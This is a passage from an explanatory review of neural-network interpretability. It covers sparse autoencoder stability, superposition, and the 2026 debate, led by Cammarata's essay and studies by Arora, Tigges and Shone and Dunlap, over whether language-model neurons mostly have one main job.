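Instability is therefore a serious problem for some autoencoders but much less so for others. The Archetypal version, designed for stability, nearly matches DUNE. DUNE's test was also easier, because DUNE has no random starting weights and its subunits only had to match others from the same original unit.

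Defenders can also point to features that recur in different networks. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from different random weights and found a close counterpart to the Arabic feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's. Features for Hebrew and for DNA sequences each had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.92. The researchers picked these features because they were easy to test, so the matches don't show how stable a typical feature is.

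Another objection is that an autoencoder explains only an approximation of the layer. In the table, the only autoencoder that preserves the network's accuracy has features that are no easier to interpret than the original units. But the drop in accuracy depends on the network. For a vision transformer trained with labels, none of the autoencoders lowered accuracy by more than about 0.2 percentage points.

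Using more features can also help. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their layer's activations with a reconstruction from 4,096 features, the reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's benefit for predicting text, and one from 131,072 features kept 94.5%. They warn that the remaining loss may involve a long tail of rare ones, in which case each further gain would require many more features.

A third worry is that the features reflect patterns in the data rather than anything the network has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the language model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The trained model's features were richer, and altering them changed the model's output in the expected way.

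### The assumption moves to the features

Like the neuron it replaces, a learned feature is a weighted sum plus a constant, clipped at zero. Researchers who show one picture or one label for a learned feature are making the single-feature assumption again, and the assumption can fail in the same ways.

When the Arabic feature's activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic script, but when it is barely active, only 25% are. Bricken and colleagues don't believe that their features are completely monosemantic and suspect that some mixing is "hiding in low activations". For example, a feature's direction may differ slightly from the one the network uses.

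The human-figure feature in Stable Diffusion has a similar gap. Szokalski and Modrzejewski synthesized images for it at three steps of the generation process, and a person appeared at only two. At the third, the search returned plain images that looked much like its starting point.

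## 2026: The dispute over whether most neurons have one main job

Researchers had turned to learned features because single neurons seemed too mixed to study. In 2026, several groups went back to studying neurons, mostly in language models, and found them much easier to understand than most of the field had assumed. One of these researchers had helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous and now thought he had misread it.

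### Tracing a behaviour through single neurons

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The neurons are in a part of each layer called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). In many recent models, neuron $k$ computes

$$a_k = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_k \cdot r)\,(u_k \cdot r), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream after rescaling, and $g_k$ and $u_k$ are two sets of weights. The first factor acts as a gate. When $g_k \cdot r$ is far below zero, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is close to zero. When the gate is open, the second factor can make the activation strongly positive or strongly negative, whereas a ReLU neuron's activation can't go below zero. If $g_k \cdot r = 3$, the gate is 2.86, so $u_k \cdot r = 2$ gives an activation of 5.7 and $u_k \cdot r = -2$ gives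 −5.7. The MLP then adds $\sum_k a_k d_k$ to the residual stream, where $d_k$ is a fixed list of weights for each neuron.

Earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoder features had used the entries of that sum, in which the neurons are already mixed together. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the activations $a_k$ instead. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let $m$ be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. They estimated each neuron's contribution to this preference as

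$$\Delta a_k\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_k}$$

where $\Delta a_k$ is the change in activation when the subject switches between singular and plural. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions, called a circuit, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{all replaced})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all replaced})}$$

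If the full model scores the correct verb 4 points above the incorrect one, the circuit alone scores it 3.8 points above, and the model with everything replaced scores the two equally, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, replacing only the circuit, which should eliminate the difference between the verbs' scores.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from MLP outputs had to be about 100 times larger. With the usual method of estimating contributions, neurons did slightly worse than autoencoder features, but a newer method eliminated the difference.

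Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations work better because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, which makes the network more likely to align its computation with individual neurons. Nothing similar makes it more likely to align its computation with individual entries of the sum.

The result weakens one argument for autoencoders, that circuits made of neurons would be impractically large. But it doesn't show that each neuron has one job. A neuron that matters for verb agreement could also matter for many unrelated tasks that a test on verbs wouldn't reveal.

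### A V shape instead of cats and cars

That October, Nick Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he called a working hypothesis. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had co-written the 2020 article that presented the cat-and-car neuron as polysemantic. He now argued that he and his colleagues had misread the main evidence for polysemantic neurons and superposition.

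The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) describes the new reading in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. In this reading, the neuron detects V shapes, including the pointed face of a fox, the front of a car, flames and the spreading jets of water from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, push its summed input below zero.

On this account, activation maximization itself caused the mistake. Because ImageNet has so many pictures of cats and dogs, a search for the highest possible activation adds whiskers and fur that raise the activation a little further. Cammarata's team adjusted the priors so that the search would activate the neuron in much the same way real images do. They also looked for the images that suppress it most.

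Flames and water jets are good evidence against the old description, "cat or car", which does not predict them. But V shapes are common, so someone who expects them can find them in many photographs. Drawings would be a stricter test, as they were for the curve detectors in 2020. If the neuron detects only the shape, a plain V should excite it about as much as a cat's face does, and a cat's face with its V-shaped outlines covered should hardly excite it.

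The suppressing images are also harder to interpret in this network than in a language model. InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so the neuron outputs zero for both a ball and a blank wall. The ball shows which inputs lower the neuron's activation before ReLU, but later layers can't use that difference because they only receive the zero.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit in which a car feature appears to spread over several dog neurons. He reports that his team traced gradients, switched off connections, and concluded that these neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, such as a car seen from the front or a dog looking at the photographer. The signal then passes to different circuits for cars and dogs.

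If the network had used superposition to save space, storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, a later neuron should recover the car from that combination, as $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$ did in the earlier example with two breeds of dog. According to Cammarata, "nothing reads that combination". He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. His claim about the connections is a stronger argument than the new label for the dog neurons, because other researchers can check it in the weights.

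### What happens when a layer has too few neurons

Cammarata acknowledges that he and his colleagues found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. But he attributes this to an old design that makes the deep layers learn badly. When he retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Such a large effect is plausible, because Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that a change in training could greatly alter the number of concept detectors while leaving accuracy about the same.

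Results from older networks may therefore not carry over to newer ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that AlexNet's neurons are a poor basis for explaining the network. Principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, gave explanations that were more complete and easier to interpret. This result is compatible with the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues, which showed only that neurons are better than random directions.

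Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, smaller networks should pack unrelated things into the same neuron. He found instead that their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

高 describes a more extreme experiment in which he cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no bypass, so all the information had to pass through those ten neurons. They remained interpretable but became broader. For instance, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

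This experiment is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, superposition appeared only when features were rare. Curves and round shapes appear in most photographs, so the toy models give little reason to expect superposition in a layer that detects them. The 300-fold range of sizes is a better test, because particular kinds of car are rare.

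Superposition might also exist in one part of a network and not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream of a well-trained language model but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. Also, a method for breaking MLPs into working parts found fewer active parts than neurons. If Linsefors is right, researchers could be correct that networks use superposition but wrong to conclude that the neurons must therefore be mixed.

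### Neurons that grow by association

Many neurons in language models still respond to things that seem to have little in common. Cammarata attributes this to recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to also detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

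The steps in such a chain can be small even when its ends are far apart. Suppose we represent each meaning as a direction, and neighbouring meanings have a cosine of 0.8, or an angle of about 37 degrees. After three steps that turn the same way, the first and last directions are 111 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.35. Someone who saw only the two ends would call the neuron polysemantic, but might call it one concept with extensions after seeing the whole chain.

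Cammarata traces the idea to a neglected passage in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which he co-authored. The idea resembles that article's description of "conjoined" neurons, such as the one for Philadelphia and Philip.

People can connect almost any two things through enough intermediate steps. Snapshots of the network during training can rule out some of these chains, because the steps of a true chain have to appear in order. If a neuron responded to "do it yourself" before "diy", the proposed history would be wrong. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He reports that they grew into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

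Even a neuron with a clear history may be hard to use. A researcher who labels the neuron "iy" will still be surprised when it fires for "do it yourself", even though the connection made sense at some point during training.

### Nine out of ten poles

Cammarata's best-known estimate is that about 90% of the neurons' poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model with freely available weights, do mainly one thing, though many also have minor extensions of it. The estimate comes from preliminary audits. About 7% of the poles have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand about 2% to 4%.

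A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. A gated neuron can be strongly positive for one kind of text and strongly negative for another, and this method counts the two poles separately. A neuron whose positive pole detects French and whose negative pole detects cooking would therefore count as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons, but each of those neurons may still have two jobs, one per pole.

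The estimate also depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says that including weaker activations mostly adds related things. When he considered only strong activations in some small samples, about 97% of what he examined was not an arbitrary mixture.

Earlier counts had been far lower. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, and the median neuron in the study by Bricken and colleagues scored 0. The models and tools have improved since then, but the test is also much easier to pass. Bricken and colleagues scored neurons over their whole range of activations, while the newer test requires only one main job at high activation. The 2% and 90% figures are therefore not directly comparable.

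The answer also depends on what counts as "one thing". Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which a judge could count as one job or two. He doesn't think the exact percentage matters much, and considers it more important to understand why things share a neuron. This is reasonable if the aim is to understand how networks learn, but someone who wants to use neuron labels to interpret a model's behaviour needs to know how often the labels will be wrong.

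The essay drew sharp criticism. The news site Newsroom America (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton's objection is partly about a different quantity, because someone could have a good label for every neuron and still not know how the neurons work together. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

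### Keeping only the strongest activations

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay. They cite 2016 work by Nguyen and colleagues among the early observations of polysemanticity. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

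They first asked how many activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, which supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations. But earlier work on image classifiers found that a neuron's highest range of activations accounts for very little of its causal effect. The two results come from different networks and different experiments. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with one another by removing the weakest ones for each token, while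 the earlier work compared different activations of the same neuron.

The 2.9% figure also comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, 17 of them dense, with no separate experts. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed for each token increased.

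| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The families are hard to compare, partly because the Gemma models span a 100-fold range of sizes and the Granite models only a fourfold one, but the direction is the same in all of them. These numbers are consistent with the claim that each neuron has one main job, since a larger model could use more specialized neurons at once. But they show that a whole prediction wouldn't be simple even if every neuron had one main job. The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found explain one choice between two verbs, while keeping all of a large model's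 predictions nearly intact takes hundreds of thousands of neurons.

The same study raises two objections to the original measurement. Tigges and colleagues left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons the model kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When the study ranked all the neurons together, the share needed fell to 12%.

The second objection is that the router can make a neuron look more selective than it is. If a neuron would respond to both recipes and tax law, but the router sends its expert only recipes, it will look like a recipe neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with k-means made the neurons look almost as selective. One could reply that a neuron that receives only recipes has one job in practice.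 The researchers haven't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. They plan a labelling study to test the 90% estimate directly.

### Descriptions that predict and texts that excite

To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use it. They then grouped activations with similar connections into modes, so very different texts belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in the network for each. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues state that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

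AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a separate model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. If half the passages in such a test excite the neuron, a description that leaves out a mode responsible for 30% of those passages can score at most 85%. So 95% is fairly good evidence that the descriptions omit no common mode. But a high score doesn't mean that the neuron has only one mode, because a description can list several.

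Random text is also an easy comparison. A passage about Colorado differs from a random passage in many ways, so the test doesn't show whether the description could distinguish it from a passage about Utah. In ordinary use, passages that excite a neuron are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1% of passages, and the judge mislabels 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages excite the neuron.

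A more demanding test required predicting the size of each activation. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted token by token from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

Agents also used the descriptions to write passages that excited neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is a form of activation maximization, but the 2009 method follows the gradient from noise, whereas an agent starts with an idea of what the neuron detects and writes an extreme example. The agents' success is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, because text based on a wrong description would rarely excite a neuron more than everything in the corpus. But like any best input, such a passage doesn't show what else excites the neuron.

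Agents can also write texts that no corpus contains. This partly answers an objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by a writer who posts as testingthewaters (2026). The writer asks which texts Goodfire used, since one reason to study a network's internals is to predict its behavior in unfamiliar situations. The writer proposes tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and glitch tokens, which are odd tokens that make models behave strangely. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had faced a similar problem when they showed patients about 90 pictures. An agent that writes from a description of ordinary text will probably not try a glitch token, so the objection still applies to triggers that nobody suspects.

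### Judging a neuron by what it adds

All of these methods start from what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what a neuron adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and published it in late November.

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same list $d_k$ to the residual stream, so any two texts that make its activation positive cause it to push the model in the same direction, even if the texts are unrelated. Shone and Dunlap interpreted that direction with the J-lens, a tool that estimates how a change in the residual stream would affect the model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

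One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. Judged by its output, the neuron has one job, though someone who looked only at its inputs would call it polysemantic, since hacking tools and the Bible are unrelated. An automated description based on its inputs doesn't mention John. The neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so searching for the text that raises its activation most would go in the wrong direction.

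The same ambiguity can occur on the input side. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) considers a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both lenders and riversides. Standard measures treat this as two concepts sharing a neuron. Ait Hou and Hwa varied the word and its meaning separately, and attribute part of the overlap to neurons that respond to the written word whatever it means. Such a neuron could be said to respond to one thing or two, depending on whether the judge counts words or meanings.

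The 1% figure depends on how well the J-lens reads a neuron's output. The lens averages over many positions in many texts, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add a lot of noise to the average. Averaging could also hide cases where later layers use the same output differently in different contexts. The figure also does not measure how many unrelated inputs make a neuron fire.

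In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons' outputs to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. These results fit the idea that neurons are cleaner in what they add than in what they respond to.

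### Which part of the assumption has returned

The claim that has returned is a weaker form of the one-concept claim, and each group weakens it differently.

| Work | What it examines | What counts as one job |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Each sign of a neuron's activation, mainly when strong | One main use, with related offshoots |
| Tigges and colleagues | Strong activations | One dominant role in the network, even for dissimilar texts |
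| Shone and Dunlap | What the neuron adds to the output | No two unrelated concepts added at once |

A neuron can satisfy one of these definitions but not another. The "John" neuron satisfies a definition based on its output, but it might have two modes if different earlier neurons activate it for the program and the Gospel. The "iy" neuron satisfies Cammarata's definition because its uses grew out of one another, although a judge who compares only the texts might disagree.

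None of the three definitions requires a neuron to have a single peak. A gated neuron can have both a positive and a negative extreme, and a neuron with several modes could have a separate peak for each. The definitions also don't support the one-image claim. Recursive generalization counts against it, since no example of "iy" would lead anyone to expect "do it yourself". A text written to excite the Colorado neuron as strongly as possible would probably be about Colorado and would not mention tornadoes.
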